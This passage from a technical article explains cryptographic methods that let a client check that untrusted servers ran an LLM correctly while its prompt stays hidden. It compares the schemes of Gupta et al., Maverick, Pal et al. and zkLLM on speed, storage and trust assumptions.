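256^17 · 206^39 = 283 from the output, and

344^5 · 169^6 = 283 from the input,

and accepts. The false result (17, 40) would give 337. With much larger numbers, nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the exponents, so the servers can't construct a false result that passes. The owner knows the exponents and could do so. A company that publishes a model therefore shouldn't also host it for clients who rely on this check. A rejection doesn't help the servers find the prompt, because an altered answer fails whatever the prompt was.

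For Llama 2-70B, the client stores 179 megabytes instead of the 140 gigabytes of weights. The construction above requires similar storage. It needs one disguised number for each input of each matrix, and at 32 bytes each, these numbers take up between 136 and 199 megabytes, depending on how many matrices the owner combines.

Gupta and colleagues report that their protocol is about 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, an earlier system that hides the prompt but doesn't check the result. Its speed probably depends heavily on the network connection. If the client computes attention and the other non-linear steps, each new token of Llama 2-70B takes about 320 round trips and, at four bytes per number, about 88 megabytes of traffic. At 100 milliseconds per round trip, the round trips alone would add 32 seconds per token.

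### Doing without the second server

*Maverick* describes a protocol that needs only one server and no trusted owner. Its check uses an error-correcting code, which spreads any mistake over many numbers. For example, the result (17, 39) can be extended with two more numbers, the first entry plus the second and the first plus twice the second, to give (17, 39, 56, 95). Extending the rows of W in the same way gives (1, 2), (3, 4), (4, 6) and (7, 10). The client picks one of the four positions at random, say the third, and checks that 4 · 5 + 6 · 6 is 56. Any false result changes at least three of the four numbers, so one check has at least a 75% chance of catching it. The real protocol combines many random positions, which makes the chance of accepting a false result negligible even if the server has unlimited computing power.

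Anyone can recompute the extended matrix, so the client doesn't have to trust whoever prepared it. She builds each mask from a few columns of a public table and already has their products with W, so removing the mask takes little work. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, her part took 7.27 milliseconds, compared with 135 milliseconds for doing the multiplication herself.

The extended matrix has more rows than the original and so takes more storage, which *Maverick* identifies as a key bottleneck for the client. With privacy switched on, the protocol also needs a round trip for each matrix product. The reported test therefore uses a setup closer to Slalom's than to a phone connected to a cloud. A trusted H200 GPU offloaded the linear layers of Qwen2.5-72B to an untrusted one over a fast direct link and spent 19 to 27 milliseconds on each generated token, excluding the time to prepare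 the masks.

### Test tokens in a hidden prompt

A server that can't read a prompt also can't tell whether part of it is a test. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, use this to add a check to existing private-inference systems. The weights are public, and a trusted party prepares a cache of short token sequences with the scores that the model should give them. The check has four steps:

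1. The client picks a sequence of three test tokens from the cache and inserts them at random positions in her prompt.
2. She sets the attention mask, which controls which tokens can influence each other, so that the test tokens interact only among themselves. They then have no effect on the reply, and the prompt has no effect on their scores.
3. The server runs the model on the hidden text and returns hidden scores for every position.
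4. The client decrypts the scores and compares those of the test tokens with the cache.

The test tokens add about 2% to the length of a 128-token prompt. A server that tries to process only the test tokens has to guess their positions, and its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 366,145.

Pal and colleagues added up the differences over all the scores to measure how far they move when a server cheats. The table gives the largest total they saw for an honest server and the smallest for each kind of cheating.

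| What the server does | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the right model, with ordinary GPU rounding differences | 4 | 11 |
| Runs the model after one extra training step | 471 | 1,090 |
| Lowers the rank of the weight matrices from 2,048 to 2,047 | 833 | 7,223 |
| Rounds the weights to 8 bits | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Runs another model of the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

They recommend rejecting any difference above a threshold of 15 to 20, which would catch every kind of cheating in the table. But they ran these models without encryption. Private-inference systems often approximate softmax and other functions, which could push even an honest server's difference over the threshold. The trusted party would then have to compute the cache with the same approximations.

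### Cheating that the test tokens miss

The test tokens show that the server ran the right model on them, but not that it processed the rest of the prompt. In systems based on secret shares, the servers can see where each token begins and ends, so they can skip some. If they skip one of the 131 tokens at random, they pass the test 98% of the time, and if they skip half, they still pass about one time in eight.

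Pal and colleagues therefore add a second test that covers every token. The client picks one of 100 noise patterns and mixes it into all the tokens of her prompt. A small trained program then identifies the pattern from the model's final internal values. On Llama 3.2 1B, it was right about 99% of the time, and the noise didn't make the model's predictions worse. A server that skips tokens has to guess the pattern, so it has at most a 1% chance of passing, which is still far higher than with a full proof.

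Honest servers can also fail this test, because the client accepts only if the program recognises the pattern at every position. If the program's errors were independent, the client would reject an honest answer to a 128-token prompt 72% of the time. The errors are probably correlated, which would lower this figure. The client could reject fewer honest answers by accepting a few mismatches, but that would let a server skip a few tokens.

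Neither test seems to stop a server that changes an answer without skipping any work. If two servers hold shares of the scores, one can add 1,000 to its share of a particular word's score at the last position. The client adds the shares and gets that word as the next token. The client notices only if the last position holds a test token, which has a probability of 2%. With the noise test, the servers return 2,048 internal values per token instead of scores, and the program reduces them to 100 numbers. Many changes to the 2,048 values leave those 100 numbers the same, so a server that knows the program could still alter the answer. A full proof limits the chance of accepting any wrong result, including one altered in these ways.

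VERITAS, a similar scheme, puts check values into the data before encryption, but *Maverick* reports that cryptographers later broke its main encodings for fully homomorphic encryption.

### The comparison with zkLLM

Pal and colleagues compared their method, running on SIGMA, with zkLLM. Both used Llama-2-7B, an A100 GPU and a prompt of 128 tokens.

| | Test tokens and noise, with SIGMA | zkLLM |
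|---|---|---|
| Generating or proving 1 token | 22.1 s | 369.7 s |
| Generating or proving 100 tokens | 2,260 s | 35,860 s |
| Checking 1 token | 0.17 s | 1.24 s |

The private method is about 16 times as fast and also hides the prompt, but it requires two servers that don't collude and gives a much weaker guarantee. Homomorphic encryption would require only one server, but systems such as THOR are too slow to keep the speed advantage.

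The published times for a slow network are probably too low. With a delay of 60 milliseconds, generating one token took 22.2 seconds, only 0.1 seconds longer than on a local network. The extra 0.1 seconds is enough for only one or two messages, but two servers computing on shares have to exchange messages throughout the model's 32 layers. That extra time roughly matches the time needed to send the client's enlarged prompt, so the published time seems to leave out the delays between the servers.

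Newer proof systems are also much faster than zkLLM. Sable proves a 4,096-token text from a model more than four times as large in 92.5 seconds, while SIGMA needs 2,260 seconds to generate 100 tokens. Test tokens therefore make sense mainly for a client who already accepts slower inference in exchange for privacy. Even for that client, the protocol by Gupta and colleagues may be better, because it checks the whole computation and would generate a token in about two seconds if its speedup over SIGMA holds on this hardware.

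### Who knows the model and whom the client trusts

All three lighter methods assume public weights, so they don't suit the hospital with its secret network or a company with a secret language model.

| | Who knows the weights | Who sees the input | What a correct result depends on | What the input's secrecy depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNets | Client and server | Client and server | The client's own copy of the weights | No protection |
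| Gazelle | The server | The client | A server that follows the protocol | Encryption and a server that follows the protocol |
| Gupta and colleagues | Everyone | The client | A model owner who doesn't collude with the servers | Two servers that don't collude |
| *Maverick* | Everyone | The client | Public tables that anyone can recompute | Masks that look random to the server |
| Pal and colleagues, with SIGMA | Everyone | The client | A trusted cache and noise program, and servers that cheat only in ways the tests detect | Two servers that don't collude |
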